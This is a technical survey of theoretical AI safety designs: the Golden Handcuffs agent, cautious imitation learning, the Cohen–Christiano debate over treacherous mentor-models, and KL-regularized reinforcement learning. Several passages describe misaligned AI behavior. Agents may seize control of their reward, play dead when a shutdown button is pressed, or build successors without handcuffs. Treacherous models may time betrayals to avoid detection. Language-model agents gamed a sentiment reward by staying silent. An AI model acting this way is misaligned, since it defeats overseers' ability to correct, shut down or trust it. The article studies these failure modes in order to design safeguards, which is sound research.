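For repeated events, suppose the right side is 1,000. The left side is 977 at $n = 36$ and 1,019 at $n = 37$, so the first 36 occurrences must all come from mentors. A mentor who drives through one red light would not free the agent to do the same. If the designers made $L$ a thousand times larger, the protection would cover about the first 6,280 occurrences.

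The trigger also works just after $E$ first happens, because a history ending at that point has a low stopping complexity. With a large enough $L$, the agent yields to the mentor at once, and the mentor can then take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. When $k$ is small, "the $k$th step after $E$" also has a short description, so the mentor keeps control for some time. The limit on $k$ has roughly the same form as the limit on $n$.

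The "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" corollary also holds for several mentors. If the mentors are short programs, a large enough $L$ ensures that the agent takes only actions that at least one of them would take. This guarantee is nearly useless for human mentors, since $K(E)$ would have to include a description of each person's behavior.

To cover events for which $K(E)+C$ is 100 bits, $L$ must be at least $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. An $L$ of 1,000 covers only events for which $K(E)+C$ is below 10 bits, and there may be none. If the wrapper program alone has 9 bits or more, the threshold in Theorem 5 exceeds 1 at this $L$, and no probability can reach it.

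### Matching the best mentor

The performance theorem compares the agent with the best mentor available at each step. Like asymptotic optimality, it starts the comparison from the agent's actual history, and so avoids the impossibility result for regret in worlds with traps. For a fixed number $\varepsilon$, let $\Delta_t$ be the amount by which the best mentor whose chance of selection is at least $\varepsilon$ would outperform the agent from step $t$ onward, or 0 if none would. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of $\Delta_t^2$ over the first $T$ steps is at most the sum of the five terms below. The last column gives the number of steps before each term falls below $T$, for $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a true world with prior weight $2^{-100}$.

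| Source of the loss | Term | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps spent in rollouts | $\frac{1}{4(1-\gamma)}\,T^{2/3}\ln T$ | $10^{8}$ |
| Future rollouts that interrupt the agent's plans | $\frac{12(L+1)^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,T^{1/3}$ | $4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Safety hand-overs | $\frac{8L(L+1)^2}{(1-\gamma)^3}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$ | $6 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Rewards beyond the end of a rollout | $6(L+1)^2\,T^{2/3}$ | $2 \times 10^{20}$ |
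| Errors in predicting what mentors achieve | $\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,T^{2/3}\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}$ | $2 \times 10^{31}$ |

Every term grows more slowly than $T$, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The theorem assumes that the true world is in the prior's support and that real rewards never fall below 0. It requires no hypotheses about the mentors.

The agent estimates that its optimizing policy does at least as well as any mentor, because that policy follows the plan with the highest estimated value. The agent can therefore fall short only through interruptions or wrong estimates. Its errors in predicting the results of its own behavior are limited, since the squared total variation distances have an expected sum of at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. That behavior includes rollouts, so an error about a mentor contributes to these errors, multiplied by the probability that the mentor's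 rollout starts at that step. For a mentor with a 10 percent chance of selection, this probability is 1 in 1,000 at step one million. The reward range is $L+1$ wide, so an error in probability can become an error in value up to $L+1$ times as large, and squaring it produces the factors of roughly $L^2$ in the table.

A separate theorem limits the safety hand-overs. Over the agent's whole life, the expected number of steps at which the trigger holds is at most

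$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(\mu)}.$$

Suppose the mixture assigns probability $\alpha$ to a negative reward at the next step, and the reward turns out not to be negative. The world-models that predicted a negative reward lose weight, and the true world gains weight on average. The true world's weight starts at $w(\mu)$ and cannot exceed 1, so the expected sum of these mistaken probabilities is at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. For forecasts $s$ steps ahead, the limit is $s$ times as large, because the agent can repeat a mistake $s$ times before the first forecast can be checked. The trigger requires negative rewards to have a discounted probability of at least $1/L$, so the number of steps at which it holds is also bounded. With the numbers used in the table, this bound is about 7 million steps.

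### The cost of the handcuffs

$\Delta_t$ is at most 1, so the sum of its squares is at most $T$, and the performance bound is uninformative until every term in it is below $T$. The term $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$ alone stays above $T$ until about $2 \times 10^{20}$ steps, or 7 trillion years at one step per second. Designers could shrink this term by making each rollout $\ln(L+1)/(1-\gamma)$ steps longer (691 steps in this example), but that would not help with the last row of the table, which is worse.

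These figures are for an $L$ that may be too small to guarantee any safety. The waiting time for the $6(L+1)^2T^{2/3}$ term grows like $L^6$, so each extra bit in the description of the feared event multiplies it by 64. For $K(E)+C = 100$, the waiting time is about $10^{183}$ steps. The agent might learn much faster, since the theorem gives only an upper bound on its losses, but Ebtekar and Cohen have no tighter bound.

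The time spent in rollouts is not a pessimistic estimate, because the algorithm fixes it in advance. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it declines like this:

| Near step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of steps in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

At one step per second, an agent reaches step $10^9$ after 32 years. An agent that looks further ahead needs more help. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the rollouts are ten times as long and still fill 78 percent of the steps near $10^9$.

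*The loss of control of AI* (Cohen, 2026), a talk abstract from a few weeks before the Golden Handcuffs paper, lists pessimism, human imitation and myopia among the ways to remove an agent's incentive to seize control of its reward. Cohen writes that these solutions appear to unavoidably reduce capability, and concludes that international coordination will be necessary to avoid a race to the bottom. The Golden Handcuffs theorems fit the claim about capability, since raising $L$ improves the safety guarantee but weakens the performance guarantee.

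### Comparison with the 2020 agent

The Golden Handcuffs agent is simpler than Cohen and Hutter's because it needs only an expected value, a threshold and a timetable. It can use several mentors, and its performance theorem compares it with the best of them. It also has a rate, though a slow one, whereas the 2020 results are purely asymptotic.

The safety bounds differ most in how they depend on the complexity of the world. The 2020 agent has to be more pessimistic the more complicated the world is, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent would need $L$ to be about a million times $2^C$ for a 20-bit event, whatever the world is like. The prior weight $w(\mu)$ still appears in the Golden Handcuffs agent's bounds on safety hand-overs and on performance, so a complicated world can make this agent slower but not less safe.

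The older design also has two advantages. It can be restricted to world-models that fit within time and memory limits, while the proof of Theorem 5 uses the full, incomputable prior. Its queries also depend on what the mentor might achieve, whereas the Golden Handcuffs agent starts mentor rollouts at random. Around step one million, there is a 1 percent chance at any given moment that the mentor will have to take control, perhaps halfway through a maneuver that only the optimizing policy had planned.

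This makes the problem of inherited situations more pressing. Good performance requires only one skilled mentor, but every mentor has to avoid the bad event from whatever situation the other mentors and the optimizing policy leave behind. Adding a mentor therefore helps performance but also adds someone who could fail to avoid the bad event.

Adventurous mentors would also reduce how many good novelties the agent has to avoid. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that formal verification might establish which adventurous mentors are safe. Theorem 5 can block only a limited number of novelties. Stopping probabilities add up to at most 1 over a life, so they can reach the theorem's threshold at no more than $(L+1)/2^{|i|+1}$ points. However, the trigger may also hold at other times.

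### Off switches and successors

Ebtekar and Cohen compare their agent with earlier designs for an AI system that lets people switch it off. One of these designs acts only while the shutdown signal is off, and plans as if the signal would always stay off. Because the shutdown button has no effect in the agent's plans, the agent has no reason to use resources to guard it. But the agent may learn that its operators expect the button to work and would scrap a machine that ignored it. It might then play dead whenever somebody presses the button. Playing dead could reduce its reward, so it may try to gain power or persuade the operators to avoid having to do so.

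The Golden Handcuffs agent has a similar weakness, because its optimizing policy plans as if no mentor would ever take over. Ebtekar and Cohen still expect it to be more robust because the trigger is internal. If something unexpected goes wrong, a mentor can take over and redirect the agent or shut it down. The optimizing policy has little reason to resist the trigger itself, since it already tries to avoid situations with a terrible expected value. The random rollouts are more like the button, because they interrupt the agent even when all is going well.

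The last problem on Ebtekar and Cohen's list is that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs. A mentor who took over from the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor. Building such a successor is an event, so a large enough $L$ would keep the optimizing policy from being the first to do it. But if the mentors routinely write and run ordinary software, the event must be defined to include unrestricted successors and exclude harmless programs, and a program that checks for it may be very long.

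### Approximating the trigger

Ebtekar and Cohen leave experiments and computable versions to future work. In August 2026, Cole Wyeth posted an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures, meaning one that a user can stop at any point and that gives better answers the longer it runs. A computable version of the agent would need a mixture of this kind and a planner.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, October 2026), a theoretical paper, is the first detailed follow-up. It considers an agent with a finite lifetime that replaces the ideal mixture with a learned predictor. Near the threshold, a small error in the predicted value can change whether the agent yields. Suwandi derives a margin within which the decision stays the same, and a more cautious threshold at which the agent yields whenever the ideal agent would. A large $L$ leaves little room for error.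 With $L = 1{,}000$, two predictors that differ by 0.1 percent in total variation can differ by 1 in value, which is the distance between an acceptable forecast of 0 and the threshold.

The errors are also likely to fall on novel histories, which are the ones the safety trigger exists for and the ones training is least likely to have covered. A limit on a predictor's average error during training only weakly limits its error on histories that training seldom reaches. If a history comes up in one training episode out of a million, the error there can be a million times the average limit, and Suwandi proves that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable.

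A predictor that always hands over control at the right moments might still be unsafe. Suwandi constructs a counterexample in which the approximate agent makes the same hand-over decisions as the ideal agent but is not guaranteed to avoid an event in a particular environment. The second half of Theorem 5 also relies on the optimizing policy choosing the action with the highest ideal value, and a learned predictor could estimate that value correctly but assign it to the wrong action.

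## Pessimism about what the mentor would do: cautious imitation

BoMAI, the 2020 pessimistic agent and Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent all maximize reward, and much of their design is meant to keep that from ending badly. An imitator has no reward to maximize. It tries to pick each action with the probability that its mentor would, so it has nothing to gain from seizing the operators' keyboard. But it also doesn't try to outperform the mentor. A faithful copy of a mediocre chess player would stay mediocre, although it could play many games at once.

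One small error can put an imitator in a situation its mentor never faced, where it is more likely to err again. Earlier theory dealt with this by assuming that the world restarts after every episode. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) dropped that assumption in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their example is a sales representative who emails clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a client, and no simulation could anticipate everything that clients will want. Their imitator therefore learns throughout its life, with no separate training phase. It needs models of the mentor but not of the world, and the mentor's policy is the only thing to which its prior must assign positive probability.

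### The lowest plausible probability

The imitator starts with a countable class of mentor-models and, like BoMAI, updates their weights only when the mentor acts. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a *top set*. The $n$th model belongs to this set if

$$w(\pi_n \mid h_{<t}) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w(\pi_m \mid h_{<t}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. In words, the model must hold at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ lets in more models and makes the imitator more cautious. With $\alpha = 0.01$ the set has at most 100 members, because the $n$th model can't hold more than $1/n$ of the weight of the top $n$.

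For each action separately, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set $\Pi^{\alpha}_t$ assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the probability left over:

$$\pi^{\alpha}(a \mid h_{<t}) = \min_{\pi \in \Pi^{\alpha}_t} \pi(a \mid h_{<t}), \qquad p_t = 1 - \sum_{a} \pi^{\alpha}(a \mid h_{<t}).$$

Suppose there are two actions and two models in the top set.

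| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Ask the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor-model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Mentor-model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With two models, the query probability is the total variation distance between them. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave A and B equal weight would average them, act with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and never query the mentor.

If A is the true mentor policy, the imitator takes action 2 itself with probability 0.3, and the mentor steps in and takes it with probability $0.2 \cdot 0.3 = 0.06$. The total is 0.36, which is 1.2 times the mentor's own probability of 0.3. In general, while the true policy is in the top set, no action is more than $1 + p_t$ times as likely as it would be under the mentor. If the mentor would never take some action, then the minimum for that action is zero, so the imitator doesn't take it either.

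### How often the imitator asks

All of this depends on the true mentor policy $\pi^m$ staying in the top set. By the same martingale argument that Cohen and Hutter used for the true world's weight, Cohen and colleagues prove that it stays there for the imitator's entire life with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^m)}.$$

To keep the failure probability at or below 1 percent, the designers must set $\alpha$ to at most a hundredth of the prior weight of the true policy. They have to guess that weight, and the paper gives no general method for doing so.

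A tiny $\alpha$ has a cost in queries. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} p_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^m)} + 12\right).$$

This bound has cubes where BoMAI's had squares. When the models in the top set disagree by $p_t$, watching the mentor provides evidence roughly proportional to $p_t^2$. The imitator watches only with probability $p_t$, so the expected evidence is roughly proportional to $p_t^3$. The total evidence it can need is finite because the models in the top set converge on the truth with a finite sum of squared errors. Unlike BoMAI's theorem, this one doesn't require a prior with finite entropy.

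Like BoMAI's bound, this one allows infinitely many queries. On average, the mentor acts in at most $s^{1/3} N^{2/3}$ of the first $N$ steps. For two actions, $w(\pi^m) = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.0001$, this is about $169{,}000 \cdot N^{2/3}$, which is more than $N$ until $N$ reaches about $5 \times 10^{15}$. Since $\alpha$ has to shrink along with $w(\pi^m)$, halving the prior weight makes $s$ sixteen times as large. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence disappointing and say they don't know whether it is necessary. They suggest the same remedy as for the 2020 agent, an initial period in which the mentor chooses every action. This should work quickly if most of the rival models make noticeably different predictions.

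The paper's toy example suggests that the bound is far too pessimistic. The mentor works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each request, she specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She picks each feature at random, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the client. This gives $3^{12}$ mentor-models, about half a million. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times as well as the right one. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client quit. Requests arrive at three steps out of eight, so it referred about 4 percent of them to the mentor. If all the mentor-models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes is about $2 \times 10^{50}$.

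The example also shows that the imitator can use a low probability from a model that the evidence strongly disfavors. At step 1,000 of one run, the true probability of a particular recommendation for the second client was 2/9, but a rival model assigned it 1/9. The evidence had reduced the rival's relative weight to about one in four million, which was still far above $\alpha$, so the imitator used 1/9.

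### Unlikely events stay unlikely

Even if the agent closely matches the mentor's probabilities at each step, small differences multiply and can make some events much more likely than under the mentor. If A and B stayed in the top set for ten steps and A were true, choosing action 2 ten times in a row would be $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, times as likely as under the mentor. The paper's main theorem limits this growth.

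It requires *fairness*, which means that the world and the mentor respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. A client who cancels on learning that a machine wrote the email would violate this condition. Let $B$ be any event in the first $t$ steps, let $P_m(B)$ be its probability if the mentor chose every action, and let $G$ be the event that the true policy never leaves the top set. Then the probability that both $B$ and $G$ happen under the imitator is at most

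$$\frac{t^2 s}{27\, W(z)^3}, \qquad z = \frac{t^{2/3} s^{1/3}}{3\, P_m(B)^{1/3}},$$

where $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by $W(z)e^{W(z)} = z$. For large $z$ it grows roughly like $\log z$. The bound therefore goes to zero as $B$ becomes less likely under the mentor, but only as fast as the inverse cube of a logarithm.

With the numbers used above ($s \approx 4.8 \times 10^{15}$) and $t = 1{,}000$, the theorem keeps the imitator's probability below 1 percent only if the mentor's is below about 1 in $10^{34{,}000{,}000}$. A cruder argument gives a better bound here. The query probability is never more than 1, so each step can at most double the ratio of the imitator's probability to the mentor's, and 1,000 steps can multiply it by at most $2^{1000}$. A mentor probability of $10^{-304}$ is then low enough. The theorem gives the better bound only after something like $10^{18}$ steps,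 so it is valuable for the form of its result. Cohen and colleagues present it as part of the first finite error bounds for any agent in general environments.

The guarantee is much stronger for an event that the mentor would *never* cause. The bound multiplies the event's probability under the mentor by a factor, and that probability is zero, so the imitator can cause the event only if the true policy drops out of the top set. The probability that this ever happens during the imitator's life is at most $\alpha/w(\pi^m)$, or 1 percent in this example. This result resembles the "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" corollary for the 2020 agent, but the event doesn't have to be easy to compute. In both cases, if the mentor might cause the event by accident, only the weaker guarantee applies.

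### The dispute over inner alignment

*Inner alignment* is the problem of preventing a learning system from running a subprogram that pursues goals of its own, called a mesa-optimizer. One of the mentor-models might predict the mentor perfectly for years, gain weight, and then predict a harmful action at a critical moment so that the imitator will carry it out. In the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen (2021) presented the imitator as a way to limit what such treacherous models could achieve. Because the imitator uses the minimum of the probabilities its top models assign to an action, rather than an average, a treacherous model can't raise the probability of a harmful action. If the true policy is also in the top set, the disagreement makes the imitator query the mentor, whose answer exposes the treacherous model. Cohen conceded that eliminating mesa-optimizers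 in practice might still be difficult.

Paul Christiano asked how many queries this would require. In one example, there are $N$ models of the mentor, one true and the rest bad, and $N$ decisions that could each lead to catastrophe. At one unknown decision, all the bad models predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one differs. At every other decision, a single bad model differs from all the others, which are right. The imitator always sees one model against the rest and can't tell whether the odd one out is the true one, so it has to query the mentor every time. The number of queries therefore grows in proportion to $1/w(\pi^m)$, whereas results in this field usually depend only on the logarithm of the prior weight $w(\pi^m)$. Christiano thought that the prior weight of a correct model of a human was probably less than $2^{-10^{14}}$, which corresponds to a program of more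 than 12 terabytes.

Cohen agreed with the conclusion and added that the paper's bound was even worse, but considered the scenario a preposterous description of early learning. If the imitator first had to predict a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that outweigh the true one would get it wrong. Each query would then eliminate a large share of these rivals, so the number of queries needed would grow only with the logarithm of their number. Once all the surviving models could predict the mentor, the true model's weight would depend on how it compared with the treacherous ones, not on the length of its program.

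That moved the argument to the ratio between the prior weight of treacherous models and that of the correct one. Christiano pointed out that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the correct one needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. The ratio would then be $2^{100}$, and making a proportional number of queries would be unworkable. Cohen's best guess was that the correct model needs fewer bits, because a treacherous model has to work out both what the mentor would do and when to betray. Christiano replied that part of a program can be more complicated than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

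They also disagreed about when treacherous models would strike. Cohen expected many of them to choose the same few moments, when they had much more to gain, so that a single query would expose them all. Treacherous models as a group would do better to spread out their betrayals and wear down the mentor, but no individual model would benefit from choosing a worse moment. Christiano answered that a competent model would choose a quieter moment if detection were nearly certain at the popular ones. Cohen compared the situation to firms that compete until none of them makes a profit, and Christiano compared it to firms that can choose among many countries and have no reason to crowd into one.

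Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point, since a model that can predict the mentor for years can presumably predict the imitator's queries too. But the timing of a betrayal affects only the number of queries. While the true policy is in the top set, the minimum blocks a betrayal at any time. Safety therefore depends on whether designers can in practice use an $\alpha$ small enough to keep the true policy there. If the true policy's weight is $2^{-100}$ even after the imitator has watched the mentor for a long time, a 1 percent failure probability with two actions gives an $s$ of around $10^{128}$. The problem might be milder in practice. As Cohen noted, exposing a single treacherous model that outweighs the truth by a factor of $n$ takes one query, not $n$. The large numbers arise only if there are many treacherous models and each betrays at a different time.

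Vanessa Kosoy proposed a simpler algorithm that makes the role of the ratio explicit. It assumes that there are two actions, that every model of the mentor is deterministic, that the malign models have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and that the true model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$. The algorithm discards every model with a prior weight below $\delta$. At each step, it adds up the prior weight of the remaining models that predict each action. If one action's total exceeds the other's by more than $\varepsilon$, that action would also have the larger total among the benign models alone, so the algorithm takes it. The algorithm also takes an action if all the remaining models predict it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor.

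While the surviving weight is well above $\varepsilon$, the two sides are nearly equal whenever the algorithm queries, so each query removes about half of the surviving weight. After that, each query removes at least one model of weight $\delta$ or more. The total number of queries is therefore roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon) + \varepsilon/\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this is about $7 + 10 = 17$ queries.

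Christiano agreed that this settled the number of queries for a mentor who never randomizes, and expected something like $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ for one who does. But Christiano still thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more. Christiano also worried that training a neural network resembles a search for the single best hypothesis, and that an algorithm that had to run many hypotheses side by side might need $\varepsilon/\delta$ times as much computation. Christiano also asked whether it is always safe to stop and wait for a human, since many such systems might all stop at once. Cohen cautioned that results for deterministic models may not hold for random ones, because probabilities that shrink to zero can still have an infinite sum.

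Nobody in the exchange showed how large the ratio is. It depends on the prior, which the next section discusses. In an undated paper, Cohen and Hutter argue more broadly that advanced imitation learners would likely not cause human extinction. They reject six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine that takes control of the imitator.

### Why closeness to a predicted mentor constrains so little

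A pure imitator can't exceed its mentor, so developers often combine imitation with reward. They first train a language model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for straying from the original model, the *base policy*. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new policy $\pi$ from the base policy $\rho$. For a single action it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)},$$

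measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). An agent that always takes an action to which the base policy gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 pays $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats. If the base policy gives an action probability zero, the price is infinite. When the base policy is the mentor itself, this is a sensible safeguard.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the base policy is a Bayesian *prediction* of the mentor. Suppose the mentor would never press a certain button, but the predictor hasn't seen enough to be sure and gives it a probability of 1 percent. That is an excellent prediction, but an optimizer that presses the button with certainty diverges from the predictor by only 4.6 nats, whereas its divergence from the real mentor is infinite. Bayesian learning ensures that the predictor rarely gives a low probability to what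 the mentor does, but not that it gives a low probability to everything the mentor would not do.

Their main theorem shows how cheap the worst behavior can be. Let $\xi$ be the universal Bayesian mixture, which serves as both base policy and world-model. Let $U$ be the utility function the agent maximizes, for instance its total reward. Suppose that an event $E$ has just happened for the first time, and choose any target $v$ below the highest value attainable. Then some policy achieves a value above $v$ while its divergence from $\xi$, summed over the whole remaining lifetime, is at most

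$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(h_{<t})\bigr) + d \ \text{ bits.}$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program for each item, and $d$ is a constant that covers a planning routine and a few lines of control code.

The proof uses the same device that made the earlier agents cautious, but here it undermines safety. For every mentor-model, there is a variant that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then follows a policy that nearly maximizes $U$. The variant's program is at most $\Delta$ bits longer, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight, and evidence from before $E$ cannot change their relative weights. When $E$ happens, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture therefore predicts that the mentor will start nearly maximizing $U$. An agent that follows this policy has a total KL divergence from the mixture of at most $\Delta$ bits.

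Suppose $\Delta = 30$, so that about a billionth of the weight is on these variants, and that the ordinary mentor-models give each move of the maximizing policy a probability of 1 in 10. Each of the agent's first moves then adds about 2.3 nats to its KL divergence from the base policy. After nine moves, the weight of the ordinary models relative to the variants has fallen by a factor of a billion, and the base policy assigns a probability of about one half to the mentor having turned into a maximizer. From then on, the base policy predicts the agent's behavior well, so further moves add almost nothing. The total is 21 nats, however long the agent runs.

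The term $K(v\,\xi(h_{<t}))$ does not solve the problem. The probability of a long history has a great many digits, but $v$ can be any value near the optimum, so the product $v\,\xi(h_{<t})$ can be a rounded number. If the history has a probability of around $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, roughly 30 bits are enough to specify the right power of two, and about 7 more bring $v$ within 1 percent of the best value.

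More training data hardly helps. The theorem holds however long the predictor has watched the mentor, and more data matters only because it leaves fewer simple events that have yet to occur, so $E$ has to be more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. For instance, a short program can always specify some round-numbered step that is still ahead. An agent with a fixed budget can use little of it by imitating the mentor until such an event occurs, then use the rest all at once. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

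Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance would make the problem worse. With a limit of 0.01, the agent could assign a probability of up to 1 percent to the plan with the highest reward, even if the base policy perfectly copied a mentor who would never follow that plan. The paper proves that under such a limit, only the reward-maximizing actions become more likely.

### The teacher who stopped talking

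Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that was then nearly state of the art. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. An episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers had trouble tuning the usual fixed penalty per token, so they instead gave the agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per episode and built the network so that the agent couldn't plan to exceed it. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

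The agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. If the teacher is silent, the student soon falls silent too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty turns are short, so many fit into an episode, and the agents switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. They used most of their budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. The agents with 10 nats did the same with moderate success.

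The researchers then had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the agents with more freedom to pursue reward as worse and more monotonous.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

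Doubling the episode length while keeping the same budget lowered the average divergence per token but didn't reduce the share of empty replies, which rose for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total divergence, not divergence per token.

The paper argues that the agent's silence was unlike the behavior of the people whose text Mixtral had learned from. A policy within 10 nats of those people could always stay silent only if about 1 in 22,000 of their conversations went that way, since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000. The paper guesses, plausibly but without measuring it, that fewer real teachers than that would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just remarked, "I didn't want to bother you." As the paper acknowledges, the experiment also doesn't test one part of the theory. In the theorem, the agent's policy is simple because a short program can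 describe it as the policy that maximizes reward, whereas silence would be simple whatever the reward was. The experiment does support the claim that a good predictor gives simple, inhuman behavior enough probability for an optimizer to exploit.

### Regularizing to a pessimistic imitator

The proposed remedy is to use the cautious imitator as the base policy, which Cohen and colleagues sum up as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the true mentor policy is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the mentor would. The penalty for each action is therefore at least as large as it would be with the mentor as the base policy, so any policy that stays within a budget relative to the imitator also stays within it relative to the mentor. The variants that turn into maximizers after $E$ may still be in the top set,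 but they can't raise the minimum probability over the set, which is what the imitator uses.

The imitator's uncertainty then also uses up some of the agent's budget. In the example with mentor-models A and B, the imitator's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. If A is true, an agent that behaves exactly like the mentor uses $0.7 \ln(0.7/0.5)$, or 0.24 nats, at each step, and exhausts a budget of 10 nats in 42 steps without gaining anything. If the models in the top set disagree completely, every minimum is zero and the budget allows no action. The agent must therefore be free not to act, and ideally it asks the mentor instead. In the paper's version, an interrupted history can count as having zero utility, which gives the agent a reason to act whenever its budget allows.

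Unlike pure imitation, this combination can do better than its mentor, but it brings back the reward and with it a reason to tamper. At any finite budget, the agent still can't commit an act of tampering that the mentor never would. But if the mentor would commit the act with a probability of one in a million in some situation, a budget of 10 nats lets the agent do it there with a probability of about 76 percent. Keeping that below 1 percent would take a budget of about 0.08 nats, which leaves little room to improve on the mentor at anything. Cohen and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, describing their proposal as a route to decent superhuman performance without catastrophe rather than to the best performance possible. They had no experimental results for it because they knew of no tractable way to approximate the pessimistic imitator.

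## Incomputability, the choice of prior, and approximations

Like the pessimistic imitator, BoMAI, the 2020 pessimistic agent and the Golden Handcuffs agent have no tractable version. Nobody could run them with the rich hypothesis classes that make their theorems interesting, partly because of the computation required. The theorems also depend on a prior that designers have no agreed way to choose, and on the true world being among the agent's hypotheses. Limiting the agent to hypotheses that need less computation makes that last condition harder to meet.

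### What a computer can approximate

The universal mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of all semicomputable world-models, is incomputable, but a program can approach it from below. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a procedure for sequences of symbols that runs all programs in parallel and adds $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total each time a program $p$ finishes printing the sequence. The total rises towards the right probability, but nobody can tell how far below it the total still is, because a slow program may yet finish.

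No program can compute the mixture outright. Suppose one could compute its forecasts for a sequence of zeros and ones. Another program could then print 0 whenever the mixture gives 1 a probability above ½, and print 1 otherwise. The mixture would give the first $t$ symbols of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But because a program generates the sequence, the mixture must also give those symbols a probability of at least that program's prior weight, however large $t$ is. If the weight is $2^{-100}$, these bounds contradict each other at the 101st symbol.

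An agent forecasts by taking the ratio of two such totals. Both totals only rise as they are computed, but their ratio can go up and down before it settles. The forecasts are therefore *limit computable*, meaning that an anytime algorithm such as Wyeth's gets arbitrarily close to them, but there is no way to tell how close it is at any given time. Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer cannot even approximate anything that lacks it.

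AIXI as Hutter first defined it, with an infinite horizon, is not limit computable. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) traces this to two causes. First, the original definition of value counts only futures that go on forever, so the planner would have to know which programs never stop printing. A recursive definition, which builds up the value one step at a time, removes this difficulty. Second, when two actions have exactly the same value, successive approximations may keep switching which one is ahead forever. An agent that accepts any action within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best doesn't have to settle such ties. With both changes, AIXI becomes limit computable.

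When the predicted value is exactly −1, the Golden Handcuffs agent's safety trigger has the same problem as a tie, and a small margin around the threshold would fix it. Stopping the computation early is a more serious problem because the unfinished programs are the slow ones, including any that need a long time to recognize a disaster.

### The cost of the time-limited agent

Cohen and Hutter's 2020 agent is computable if its designers restrict it to world-models that run within fixed limits on time and memory. An appendix to the paper gives an algorithm that finds the set of plausible world-models and then plans.

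To find the plausible set, the algorithm goes through the world-models in order of prior weight and multiplies each weight by the probability the model assigned to the history. It can stop when no unchecked model could still belong to the set. But an unchecked model might have predicted the whole history perfectly, so the algorithm has to check every model whose prior weight is larger than the products for the good models. If each step of the world involves one random bit, even the true world-model assigns a 1,000-step history a probability of only $2^{-1000}$. With a prior that halves for each extra bit, the algorithm must then check programs of 1,000 bits and more. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of that length, and the search grows with every step the agent takes.

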